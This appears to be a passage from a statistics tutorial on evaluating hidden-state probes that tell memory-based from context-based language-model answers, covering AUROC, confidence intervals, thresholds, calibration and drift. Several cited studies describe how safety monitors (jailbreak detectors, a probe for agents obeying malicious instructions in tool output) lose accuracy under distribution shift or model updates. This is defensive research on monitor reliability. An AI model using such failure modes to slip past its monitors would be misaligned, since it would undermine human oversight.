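A probe labels an answer "memory" if the answer's score wᵀh is above a threshold. The *detection rate*, also called recall or the true-positive rate, is the share of memory answers that score above the threshold. The *false-alarm rate*, or false-positive rate, is the share of context answers that score above it. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold.

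Suppose four memory answers score 2.1, 1.4, 0.9 and 0.3, and four context answers score 1.1, 0.5, −0.2 and −0.8. Lowering the threshold past one score at a time gives these points:

| Threshold just below | Source of that answer | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | memory | 25% | 0% |
| 1.4 | memory | 50% | 0% |
| 1.1 | context | 50% | 25% |
| 0.9 | memory | 75% | 25% |
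| 0.5 | context | 75% | 50% |
| 0.3 | memory | 100% | 50% |
| −0.2 | context | 100% | 75% |
| −0.8 | context | 100% | 100% |

The curve moves up at each memory answer and to the right at each context answer. The area under it consists of four strips, each 0.25 wide, with heights of 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1. The AUROC is therefore 0.25 × 3.25 = 0.8125.

Counting pairs gives the same number. There are 4 × 4 = 16 ways to pair a memory answer with a context answer. The memory answers at 2.1 and 1.4 score higher than all four context answers, the one at 0.9 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.3 scores higher than two. The memory answer therefore scores higher in 13 of the 16 pairs, or 0.8125. The two methods agree because the height of the strip at each context answer is the share of memory answers that score higher than it.

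A tie counts as half a win, so if the third memory answer had scored 1.1 instead of 0.9, the AUROC would be 13.5/16 = 0.84. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, explained this pair-counting interpretation to radiologists and stressed that it makes no assumption about how the scores are distributed. In their example, a reader rated 109 brain scans on a five-point scale. Counting pairs gave an AUROC of 0.893, while a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings gave 0.911, because the coarse scale produced many ties.

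A common programming error is to compute the AUROC from the probe's predicted labels, which take only two values, instead of its scores. In scikit-learn, `roc_auc_score(y, probe.decision_function(H))` uses the scores, but replacing `decision_function` with `predict` passes in the labels. The result is then the average of the detection rate and the share of context answers labelled correctly, both at a single threshold. This value is usually plausible but too low.

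### The link to the distance between the classes

Let Δ be the distance between the average memory score and the average context score, in units of the within-class standard deviation. It equals wᵀδ/√(wᵀΣw), the square root of Fisher's criterion J when the memory average is higher. If the scores in both classes follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread, the difference between a random memory score and a random context score is also Gaussian. Its mean is Δ and its variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the probability that it is positive is

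AUROC = Φ(Δ/√2)

When the classes are equally common, the most accurate threshold lies halfway between the two averages, at a distance of Δ/2 from each. The share of answers on the correct side is

best accuracy = Φ(Δ/2)

For the Fisher discriminant in the earlier two-dimensional example, J is 4.25 and Δ is 2.06, so the AUROC is 0.93 and the best accuracy is 0.85.

| Δ | AUROC | Best accuracy, equal classes |
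|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 1.5 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| 2.06 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.98 |

The AUROC changes less and less as Δ grows, so near the top of the scale a weaker probe can score almost as high as a stronger one. Raising the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.62 takes an increase in Δ of about 0.07, while raising it from 0.96 to 0.98 takes about 0.43. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* therefore converts AUROCs back to distances, with Δ = √2 Φ⁻¹(AUROC), when it tests how well a probe works after a linear map transfers it from one language model to another. The transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC but only 65% to 79% of the distance.

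The formula can be accurate even when the scores are not exactly Gaussian. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, statistical tests rejected a Gaussian shape in every case. The classes lay 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along the mean difference, for which the formula predicts AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.87, and the measured values covered the same range.

The equal-spread formula fails more seriously when the classes differ in both spread and size. For Gaussian scores with unequal spread, the AUROC is Φ of the difference in averages divided by √(s₁² + s₀²), where s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of the memory and context scores. If the averages differ by 2, s₁ is 2 and s₀ is 1, the AUROC is Φ(2/√5) = 0.81. But if only 5% of the examples are memory answers, the pooled variance comes mostly from the context class, and the equal-spread formula gives 0.91.

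The formula is also inaccurate when scores are skewed. Half of the memory answers might have the same score distribution as context answers, while the other half score four standard deviations higher, perhaps because the probe responds only to very famous subjects. The AUROC is then 0.75, but the formula gives 0.79. A histogram of the held-out scores for each class would show the skew, and counting pairs gives the right AUROC in every case.

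### How uncertain the value is

An AUROC from a finite test set varies with the examples that happen to be in it. Hanley and McNeil's standard error for an AUROC of A, with n₁ memory and n₀ context examples, is

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₀ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₀)}

Q₁ is the probability that two random memory examples both outscore one random context example. Q₂ is the probability that one random memory example outscores two random context examples. Hanley and McNeil show how to estimate both from the data, but the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A) usually suffice. For A = 0.93 and 100 examples per class:

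- Q₁ = 0.93/1.07 = 0.8692
- Q₂ = 2 × 0.8649/1.93 = 0.8963
- SE = √[(0.0651 + 99 × 0.0043 + 99 × 0.0314)/10,000] = 0.019

The 95% interval is 0.93 ± 1.96 × 0.019, or roughly 0.89 to 0.97. Other test sets give:

| Memory examples | Context examples | SE at AUROC 0.75 | SE at AUROC 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 0.069 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.034 | 0.019 |
| 400 | 400 | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.008 | 0.004 |

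Halving the standard error takes four times as many examples. The standard error depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. At an AUROC of 0.93, a test set of 20 memory and 380 context answers has a standard error of 0.040, about the same as a test set with 25 of each, which has one-eighth as many examples.

When the AUROC is near 1, the symmetric interval can extend above 1, which is impossible for an AUROC. With 25 examples per class and an AUROC of 0.99, it runs from 0.96 to 1.02. The *bootstrap* avoids this by drawing new test sets from the original one, with replacement, and computing the AUROC for each.

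Both methods give intervals that are too narrow if they treat related rows as independent. Suppose the 100 memory examples consist of five questions, each about a different company and paraphrased 20 times, and the 100 context examples are built the same way from five other companies. If the probe gives all paraphrases about one company nearly the same score, the test set effectively has five independent examples per class, not 100. The standard error is then about 0.09 instead of 0.019. A bootstrap that resamples rows would still give too narrow an interval, because nearly every resample would contain all ten companies.

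Resampling whole entities solves the problem:

1. List the entities in the test set, such as Nintendo.
2. Draw the same number of entities with replacement.
3. Include every row of each drawn entity, and include them twice if the entity comes up twice.
4. Compute the AUROC with the probe unchanged.
5. Repeat at least 1,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* does this with TruthfulQA, drawing each question together with all its answers. With only ten entities, even this interval is unreliable, because ten are too few to estimate how much entities vary.

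*PARALLAX* (2026), which checks whether hallucination detectors rely on artifacts of their test data, counts an AUROC above 0.85 as reliably high only if the lower end of its bootstrap interval is at least 0.80. The cutoff is arbitrary, but it discourages strong claims from small test sets. The paper's bootstrap keeps the fitted probe fixed, as in step 4, so the interval leaves out the variation from training the probe on different examples.

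### What the AUROC leaves out

The AUROC does not depend on how common each class is, so it is useful for comparing test sets with different class shares. But a user of a monitor usually wants to know its *precision*, the share of its alarms that are correct.

Take the probe with Δ = 2.06 and an AUROC of 0.93. A threshold that detects 80% of memory answers raises false alarms on 11% of context answers. The table shows what this means for 1,000 answers:

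| | Half from memory | 5% from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Memory answers | 500 | 50 |
| Memory answers detected | 400 | 40 |
| False alarms | 56 | 106 |
| Precision | 88% | 27% |
| Accuracy | 84% | 88% |
| F1 for the memory class | 0.84 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.93 |

When only 5% of answers come from memory, almost three out of four alarms are wrong. Accuracy is misleading here because it rises from 84% to 88%, and a monitor that labelled every answer "context" would score 95%. F1 falls by half, although the probe and its threshold are the same.

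The AUROC also doesn't measure whether a particular threshold works. With the midpoint as the threshold, this probe raises false alarms on 15% of context answers. If new prompts are longer and every score rises by one within-class standard deviation, the false-alarm rate climbs to 49%, but the AUROC stays the same because the ranking does not change. The next section covers how to choose and check a threshold.

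The AUROC averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates from 0 to 100%. Half of that range lies above 50%, where no monitor would be useful. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the probe with an AUROC of 0.93 detects only 40% of memory answers.

Probes with the same AUROC can have very different detection rates when the false-alarm rate is low. In the skewed example, where half of the memory answers stand out clearly and the rest look like context, the AUROC was 0.75. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, that probe detects 48% of memory answers, while a probe with Gaussian scores and the same AUROC detects 8%. When few false alarms are acceptable, it is therefore better to compare detection rates at a fixed false-alarm rate, or to use a *partial AUROC*, which measures only the area up to a chosen false-alarm rate.

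### Values below 0.5

An AUROC of 0.30 means that memory answers usually score lower than context answers. Reversing the sign of every score would change it to 0.70. This is harmless if the researcher finds a coding error, such as swapped labels, or decides on it using training or validation data. It is not allowed in response to the test result, because any AUROC that fell below 0.5 by chance would then be reported as above 0.5.

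With no signal and 100 examples per class, the AUROC averages 0.50. If the researcher flips every value below 0.5, the average rises to 0.53. The average after flipping is 0.57 with 25 examples per class and 0.61 with 10. Some software flips values automatically. The widely used R package pROC chooses the direction from the data by default, so even randomized data give an area above 0.5 on average, according to the *Frequently asked questions* in its documentation. Users can prevent this by setting the `direction` argument themselves.

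The training data fix the sign of a Fisher discriminant, since δ is the memory average minus the context average. For scores that need no training, researchers have to choose the sign based on what the score means. Goel and colleagues tested whether measures of a model's uncertainty could detect planted errors, and chose all the signs in advance so that a higher value should indicate an error. For Qwen3-4B in its reasoning mode, one measure had an AUROC of 0.308, which they reported without reversing the sign. Such a low value can be informative, since it suggests that the model was less uncertain when its context contained an error. Confirming this would take new data, with the reversed sign chosen beforehand.

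A low AUROC can also come from the evaluation procedure. *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) reports AUROCs consistently below 0.5 on random data with one example held out at a time. Holding out an example lowers its class's share of the training data. If there are 10 memory and 10 context examples whose hidden states carry no information, the probe might predict the share of memory answers in its training data. That share is 9/19 (47%) when a memory example is held out and 10/19 (53%) when a context example is held out. Every context example therefore scores higher than every memory example, and the AUROC is 0.

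### Pooling folds and datasets

A milder form of the same bias occurs when a researcher pools scores from larger folds with unequal class shares. *Characterizing Scanpath Decoding Pipelines with Perturbation Profiles* (2026), a study that predicts properties of readers from their eye movements, measured it with shuffled labels. In one task, pooling gave an average AUROC of 0.41 with unbalanced folds and 0.48 to 0.49 with balanced ones.

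Averaging the AUROC over folds also avoids comparing raw LDA scores from different probes, but *Tournament Leave-pair-out Cross-validation for Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis* (2018) notes that the average varies a lot when the dataset is small, and that a fold without any positive examples has no AUROC. An alternative is to hold out one memory and one context example at a time, fit the probe on the rest, and record whether the memory example scores higher. The AUROC is the share of pairs for which it does. This takes 2,500 fits for 50 examples per class, which is practical for LDA at one layer but slow in a layer sweep.

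The standard deviation across folds is not a substitute for the standard error, because the folds share most of their training data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) warns against treating them as independent repetitions for this reason. It also notes that pooling rows gives more weight to groups with many rows. If Nintendo has 40 rows and most companies have two, a pooled AUROC partly measures how well the probe does on Nintendo.

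A probe that cannot detect the source within any single dataset can still get a high AUROC when you pool the datasets. Suppose dataset A is 80% memory answers and dataset B is 20%, both are the same size, and the probe scores every prompt from A higher than every prompt from B but scores prompts randomly within each dataset. In the pooled data, 64% of memory–context pairs take the memory answer from A and the context answer from B, and the probe ranks all of these correctly. Another 32% come from a single dataset, and it ranks half of them correctly. The pooled AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80, compared with 0.50 in each dataset. Pooling relations, entities or prompt templates with different class shares has the same effect.

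Computing the AUROC within each group removes this effect. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) compares hallucination scores only among answers to the same question. It tested three detectors this way. On TruthfulQA, one of them, HARP, did noticeably worse than on pooled answers, which suggests that it had relied more on differences between questions. A detector that gives the same score to every answer to a question gets exactly 0.5. A knowledge-source probe at the last prompt token would also get 0.5 if the model sampled several answers to one prompt, because all the answers share that token's hidden state.

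The AUROC is undefined when the test set contains only one class, because there are no positive-negative pairs to count. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) encountered this problem on one long-text dataset, where every labelled answer from Llama 3.3 70B was a hallucination. The AUROC is also undefined on the one-class SQuAD and WebQuestions sets that Brink and colleagues used. For a one-class set, the figure to report is the share of answers on the correct side of a threshold fixed beforehand.

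### A higher AUROC does not guarantee a more useful monitor

One use of a probe is as a *gate*, which holds back answers with suspicious scores. Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues (2026), in *SIRIN*, a toolkit for detecting answers that the supplied text does not support, tested such a gate on three systems that store information from past conversations and retrieve it for new questions. (The stored text reaches the language model through the prompt, so it is context, not parametric memory.) Their probe read the model's hidden states and estimated whether each answer was faithful to the retrieved text. The gate withheld the 20% of answers that looked least faithful. The last column follows from the two accuracy figures:

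| System | Probe AUROC for faithfulness | Accuracy without gate | Accuracy with gate | Accuracy of withheld answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleMem | 0.793 | 62.4% | 71.7% | about 25% |
| LightMem | 0.844 | 50.2% | 50.0% | about 51% |
| Mem0 | 0.876 | 37.8% | 39.8% | about 30% |

The gate helped most on SimpleMem, where the AUROC was lowest. On LightMem it didn't raise accuracy, because the withheld answers were correct about as often as the others. The probe still worked as trained, since a separate model classified 33.1% of LightMem's answers as unfaithful without the gate and 26.1% with it. Many of the unfaithful answers were evidently correct.

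The comparison covers only three systems, and the SimpleMem accuracies come from a slightly different set of questions and labels than its AUROC. But the mismatch can arise with any system, because a gate that withholds memory answers improves accuracy only if those answers are wrong more often than the rest, which an AUROC for knowledge source does not measure. Goel and colleagues found an even larger gap with a single probe, which detected planted errors with an AUROC above 0.98 but was near chance at predicting whether the error would make the final answer wrong.

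### Comparing numbers from different papers

Tighidet and colleagues report an accuracy of 87% for knowledge source, Brink and colleagues report a macro-F1 of up to 0.96, and *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* reports an AUROC of 0.920 for LDA on hallucinations. These numbers should not be ranked, even if all three measured the same property, because they are different metrics. For example, with Gaussian scores and equal classes, an accuracy of 87% corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.94, which is higher than the reported 0.920. This conversion is only illustrative, since nobody has checked its assumptions for those probes.

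F1 can't be converted to an AUROC without the class shares and the threshold. On one part of RAGTruth, a collection of model responses with human labels for hallucination, one detector that Parchiev and colleagues tested had an AUROC of 0.490 and an F1 of 0.783. On another part, a different detector had an AUROC of 0.880 and an F1 of 0.530. Ranking by F1 would put the first detector ahead, even though its AUROC is no better than chance. A rule that flags every response would get the same F1 if about 64% of the responses were hallucinations, and the detector was probably doing something close to that.

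Two AUROCs are comparable only if they were computed on the same examples. A test set with famous subjects and absurd planted answers is easier than one with obscure subjects and plausible answers, and this can change the AUROC more than the choice of probe does. Even when test sets are equally difficult, detecting a small difference takes many examples. Hanley and McNeil calculated that an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90 requires 176 examples per class for each probe, while 0.90 and 0.925 require 960.

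Those figures assume a separate test set for each probe. Scoring both probes on the same examples usually requires fewer examples, because one that is hard for one probe is often hard for the other. The researcher can resample entities as before, compute the difference between the two AUROCs on each resample, and take the interval of those differences. This interval can exclude zero even when the probes' separate intervals overlap.

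## Setting a threshold and calibrating probabilities

Researchers use the word "calibration" for two tasks. One is choosing a threshold with a known error rate, such as false alarms on 5% of context answers. The other is converting scores into probabilities, so that about 80% of answers scored 0.8 really come from memory. A monitor that only raises alarms needs a threshold. Probabilities help when one kind of error is worse than the other. For example, if missing a memory answer is four times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should raise an alarm whenever the probability of memory exceeds 20%.

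Neither setting a threshold nor calibrating with a strictly increasing function changes the AUROC, because the threshold leaves the scores as they are and the function preserves their order.

### A threshold for a target false-alarm rate

The false-alarm rate depends only on context answers. Suppose the calibration split has 200 of them and the target is 5%:

1. Score the 200 context answers with the finished probe, and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
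2. Multiply the target by the number of answers plus one, and round down: 0.05 × 201 = 10.05, which gives 10.
3. Use the 10th-highest score as the threshold, and label an answer "memory" only if it scores strictly higher.
4. Measure the detection rate at this threshold on memory answers from the test set.

Step 2 is the finite-sample rule from *conformal prediction*, a family of methods that derive error guarantees from ranks. If a new context answer is ranked together with the 200 calibration answers, it is equally likely to land in any of the 201 places. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a probability of 10/201, or 4.98%. Using the 11th-highest calibration score as the threshold would give an expected false-alarm rate of 11/201, or 5.5%, even though exactly 5% of the calibration answers exceed that score. The rule requires at least 19 context answers for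 a 5% target and 99 for a 1% target.

The guarantee assumes *exchangeability*, meaning the calibration answers and the new answer are equally likely to appear in any order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) uses a conformal threshold to detect when robots fail at a task, and limits its guarantee to successful runs under familiar conditions because of this assumption.

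The 5% false-alarm rate holds even if the scores aren't Gaussian or the probe can't distinguish memory answers from context answers. A random direction would also give 5% false alarms, but it would detect only about 5% of memory answers, which is why step 4 matters.

The 4.98% is an average over all possible calibration sets of 200 context answers. The true false-alarm rate varies from set to set. If there are no ties, it follows a Beta(10, 191) distribution and lies between 2.4% and 8.4% for 95% of sets. With 1,000 context answers, the range narrows to about 3.7% to 6.4%.

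Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, uses a stricter rule that keeps the true false-alarm rate within the target with 95% confidence. For 200 context answers and a 5% target, it sets the threshold at the 5th-highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 2.5%. At that rate, the Gaussian probe with an AUROC of 0.93 detects 54% of memory answers, compared with 66% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The strict rule also needs at least 59 context answers for a 5% target and 299 for 1%. One of Gao's experiments, which monitored an agent using a web browser, had only 23 independent negative examples. No threshold qualified, so the monitor never raised an alarm, and Gao warns against reporting its zero false alarms as a success.

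These counts include only independent examples, not paraphrases of them. Each example must also be the same unit that the monitor will classify, such as a single name or a whole answer. If an answer contains ten names and the probe has a 5% false-alarm rate on each, then assuming independent errors, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. To control the rate per answer, the researcher can record the highest score in each calibration answer that comes entirely from context, and apply the rule to those maxima.

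Goel and colleagues set the threshold with *Youden's rule*, which maximizes the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, and compared it with a threshold at the 99th percentile of the negative scores. Parchiev and colleagues chose the threshold that maximized F1 on the training data. The best threshold for F1 depends on how common each class is, so it may not suit a system where memory answers are rarer than in the training data. Thresholds based on training scores are especially risky for LDA, because new context answers tend to score higher than the training ones and cause extra false alarms.

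### Why LDA's own probabilities are too extreme

The LDA score plus the bias b gives the correct log-odds of memory only if LDA's Gaussian assumptions hold and the researcher knows δ and Σ exactly. In that case, the average scores of the two classes differ by δᵀΣ⁻¹δ, which is also the variance of the scores within each class. When the researcher estimates δ and Σ, the variance grows more than the difference does.

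Wang and Jiang (2017), in *On the dimension effect of regularized linear discriminant analysis*, give the formulas for the estimated inverse covariance matrix. Take the earlier setting with 50 dimensions, 100 training examples per class and a best possible AUROC of 0.76, which corresponds to δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 1. For new answers:

- the average scores of the two classes differ by about 198/147 = 1.35
- the variance within each class is about 2.45 × (1 + 1) = 4.90, where the second 1 comes from errors in the estimated averages
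- the correct log-odds are therefore about 1.35/4.90 = 0.275 times what LDA reports

An answer with reported log-odds of 2 gets a probability of 88%, but the correct figure is 63%. Ridge shrinkage reduces this overconfidence by making all the scores smaller, but heavy shrinkage can leave the probabilities too close to 50%.

Unequal class sizes in the training data add a second error. Wang and Jiang show that estimation noise biases the LDA intercept toward the larger class. With 50 memory and 150 context examples in the same 50 dimensions, the probe's log-odds of memory are about 0.45 too low on average, even after accounting for the class proportions.

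### Platt scaling

*Platt scaling* corrects both errors with two numbers, A and B:

probability of memory = 1 / (1 + exp(−(A × score + B)))

1. Score the calibration split, including both classes, with the finished probe.
2. Fit a logistic regression with the score as its only input and the source label as its target. Its weight is A and its intercept is B.
3. Check that A is positive. A negative value would reverse the ranking and usually means a coding error or a probe that doesn't work.
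4. Apply the formula to new scores, without changing A or B.

In the 50-dimensional example, A would be about 0.275. If the scores in both classes are Gaussian with the same spread, the true log-odds are a linear function of the score, which is the form Platt scaling assumes. Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, prove a related result for linear classifiers with roughly as many features as training examples. Unpenalized logistic regression is badly miscalibrated in that setting, but under their assumptions Platt scaling corrects it if the calibration set is large enough.

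Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, so it can work with a small calibration split. With 100 examples, though, the offset B is uncertain by at least ±0.4, so the true probability behind a reported 50% could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. With 400 examples, the range is about 45% to 55%.

### Isotonic regression

*Isotonic regression* assumes only that the probability of memory never falls as the score rises. The usual algorithm works as follows:

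1. Sort the calibration answers by score, and give each memory answer the value 1 and each context answer the value 0.
2. Wherever a value is lower than the one before it, merge the two into a block and replace both with their average.
3. Keep merging neighboring blocks until the values never decrease.
4. Give a new answer the value of the block its score falls in, or interpolate between blocks.

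The eight answers from the ROC example, sorted from lowest to highest score, have the labels 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. Merging gives 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. The function is not strictly increasing, so it creates ties, and the AUROC on these eight answers rises from 0.81 to 0.875. The method used their labels to decide what to merge, so this isn't a real improvement. On new answers, ties can lower the AUROC. It is therefore better to compute the AUROC from the original scores.

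The example also shows how isotonic regression overfits, since it assigns a probability of exactly 0% to the lowest scores based on two answers. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes isotonic regression as more powerful than Platt scaling but more prone to overfitting. A thousand calibration examples is a reasonable minimum for isotonic regression, and Platt scaling is safer with fewer.

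### Reliability diagrams and the Brier score

A *reliability diagram* compares predicted probabilities with what actually happened. The researcher sorts test answers into bins by predicted probability, then plots the share of each bin that came from memory against the bin's average prediction. Well-calibrated probabilities lie near the diagonal. For LDA's raw probabilities in the 50-dimensional example, with equal classes, the expected values are:

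| Predicted probability of memory | Share of all answers | Average prediction | Actually from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 17% | 4% | 28% |
| 10–30% | 19% | 19% | 40% |
| 30–50% | 14% | 40% | 47% |
| 50–70% | 14% | 60% | 53% |
| 70–90% | 19% | 81% | 60% |
| 90–100% | 17% | 96% | 72% |

The line is much flatter than the diagonal, which is typical of overconfidence. If the line were parallel to the diagonal but above or below it, the likely cause would be a wrong intercept or class share.

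The *Brier score* is the average of (p − y)², where p is the predicted probability of memory and y is 1 for memory and 0 for context. Lower is better. The raw probabilities in this example have an expected Brier score of 0.27, which is worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. Platt scaling lowers it to 0.23 and leaves the AUROC at 0.67. The score depends on the share of answers in each class, so it should be compared with a baseline. If 5% of answers come from memory, always predicting 5% gives a score of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475, which is low even though the prediction doesn't help identify which answers come from memory.

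Another common summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), the average gap between the last two columns of such a table, weighted by the size of each bin. It is about 0.18 here. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) reports the ECE of logistic-regression probes that predict whether medical answers are true. Across four models and four writing styles, the average was 0.341 for raw probabilities, 0.234 after isotonic regression and 0.135 after Platt scaling, with about 100 calibration examples each time.

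Mishra and colleagues note that the ECE of nearly all the probes stayed above 0.05, the usual cutoff for good calibration. But with ten bins and only about 100 test examples, even perfectly calibrated probabilities would have an ECE of roughly 0.1, because the observed share in each bin is noisy. Much of the remaining 0.135 may therefore be sampling error.

*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) compared calibration methods for machine-learning predictions in general. Isotonic regression lowered the Brier score from 0.062 to 0.025, slightly better than the 0.029 reached with Platt scaling. Platt scaling did better on log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes.

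### Correcting for the class share

Suppose a probe calibrated on equal numbers of memory and context answers gives an answer an 88% probability of memory. In the deployed system, only 5% of answers come from memory, so there are 19 context answers for each memory answer. The correction is:

1. Convert the probability to log-odds: ln(0.88/0.12) = 1.99.
2. Subtract ln 19, which is 2.94: 1.99 − 2.94 = −0.95.
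3. Convert back: 1/(1 + e^0.95) = 0.28, or 28%.

Counting gives the same result. If the two classes were equally common, there would be 88 memory answers for every 12 context answers at this score. When context answers are 19 times as common as memory answers, there are 12 × 19 = 228 context answers for every 88 memory answers, so 88 of every 316 answers at this score, or 28%, come from memory.

If the calibration classes are unequal, the amount to add to the log-odds is log(new ratio / old ratio), where each ratio is memory to context. After Platt scaling, the old ratio is that of the calibration split, regardless of the training set's ratio. Overconfidence has to be corrected before this adjustment. If the 88% came straight from the 50-dimensional LDA probe and should have been 63%, the adjusted probability at a 5% memory share is 8%, not 28%.

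The correction is valid only if the mix of memory and context answers changes but the distribution of scores within each class does not. It would fail if the memory answers in calibration were mostly about famous companies and those in deployment were about obscure ones. A threshold set to give a chosen false-alarm rate needs no correction, since it depends only on context answers. The threshold that maximizes accuracy rises by ln 19 on the log-odds scale.

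The share of memory answers in deployment is often unknown, but it can be estimated from unlabelled answers. Suppose a threshold detects 80% of memory answers, raises false alarms on 11.1% of context answers, and flags 14.6% of all answers in deployment. The memory share is then (14.6 − 11.1)/(80 − 11.1), or about 5%. This estimate is sensitive to changes in the false-alarm rate. If that rate has risen to 13%, the same calculation gives 2.4%.

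### When the scores move but the ranking survives

A new prompt template might add roughly the same vector v to every hidden state, which changes every score by wᵀv and leaves the ranking intact. LDA can be especially sensitive to this because it gives large weights to low-variance directions. In the two-dimensional example with w = (0.25, 4), a shift of 0.5 in the second coordinate raises every score by 2, or 0.97 standard deviations, which increases a 5% false-alarm rate to 25%. With the plain mean difference, the same shift increases it only to 8%.

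In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) measured increases of this size for another kind of probe, a logistic regression on hidden states. The probe detects jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. They set its threshold for 5% false alarms using 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions, then tested it on harmless prompts from real chatbot users. Across four models and two sets of user prompts, the false-alarm rate was 12% to 26%. Chance alone would explain rates up to about 9%.

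Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brought the false alarm rate back to between 3% and 5%, but it also lowered the average attack detection rate from 95% to 71% on Llama-2 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. Some of the earlier detections had depended on a threshold that was too low for real traffic.

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) reports a similar failure for mean-difference probes that detect unsafe requests. A threshold set for 5% false alarms on one set of harmless prompts gave 27% on another, and 31% when the probe also came from a different model. Resetting the threshold on half of the 250 new harmless prompts brought the rate on the other half to about 5%. The rate can also fall below the target. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), a probe with a threshold meant to flag 10% of tokens flagged 12.7% in chat instructions but only 3.8% in answers full of numbers.

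Gao found that a threshold chosen with a formal guarantee can still exceed its false-alarm limit on test data. For a probe that predicted whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output, the strict rule selected a threshold for at most 10% false alarms. The false-alarm rate on the test cases was 18.7%, a result with a probability of about 0.2% if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. Another version of the probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% false-alarm threshold.

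Probabilities also transfer poorly. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studied language models that grade other models' responses. For one grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Platt scaling fitted on a different subject area worsened the Brier score by 0.052, while fitting it on 16 labelled examples from the right area improved the score by the same amount.

A few labelled examples can correct a threshold that is far off. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes probes that predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. On new datasets where "enough" was rare, resetting the threshold with eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of the accuracy gap between the original threshold and the best possible one. But even the best threshold beat always answering "not enough" by at most 2.8 points, so most of the gain came from the probes no longer calling nearly every video sufficient.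 Eight examples are also far too few to establish a 5% false-alarm rate.

### Detecting drift and deciding what to refit

The easiest check, which needs no labels, is to compare the recent average score, its spread and the share of alarms with their values during calibration. A change is a reason to investigate, but it could come from a different mix of memory and context answers rather than a shift in the scores within each type.

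Rerunning a fixed set of prompts avoids this ambiguity after a change of template, quantisation (storing the model's weights at lower precision) or model version. The researcher has to check the labels again, because the changed model may know different facts or follow the prompt less often. A new dataset requires new labelled examples. If the threshold was set from 200 context answers with a 5% target alarm rate, about ten of 200 new context answers should trigger alarms. Without a shift, twenty or more would do so only about 3% of the time.

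*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) separates two failures that a high false-alarm rate can reflect: the threshold may be in the wrong place for the new data, or the fitted direction may no longer rank examples correctly. The AUROC on new labelled answers distinguishes them:

| Result on new labelled answers | What to do |
|---|---|
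| AUROC about the same, false-alarm rate wrong | Reset the threshold and refit Platt scaling |
| AUROC and false-alarm rate about the same, memory share different | Correct the probabilities for the class share |
| AUROC much lower, but a newly fitted probe restores it | Refit the direction, then the threshold and Platt scaling |
| AUROC much lower, even for a newly fitted probe | Check the labels, token and layer before using any probe |

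AUROC alone doesn't show whether one threshold will work across writing styles. When Mishra and colleagues rewrote the same medical facts in other styles, AUROC fell by only about 0.10 on average, but the best threshold for one model ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across the styles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Fine-tuning is the change most likely to require a new probe direction. Duan (*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, 2026) trained probes for four safety-related properties on two models and tested them, unchanged, after 12 kinds of update. AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of cases after quantisation, but in 43% to 54% after fine-tuning. Retraining the probes on the updated models recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was still there but the old direction no longer matched it.

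Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new hidden states to the old ones, and applies the original probe to the mapped states. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. The threshold still needs checking after this repair and after quantisation.

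## Controls for shortcuts and chance

A probe can reach a high AUROC without detecting the knowledge source if the memory and context examples also differ in entity fame, prompt length, wording, instruction, answer, or whether they include a passage. A probe can also score well by chance, especially when the researcher tries many layers.

The table lists controls for these problems, roughly from cheapest to most laborious.

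| Control | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
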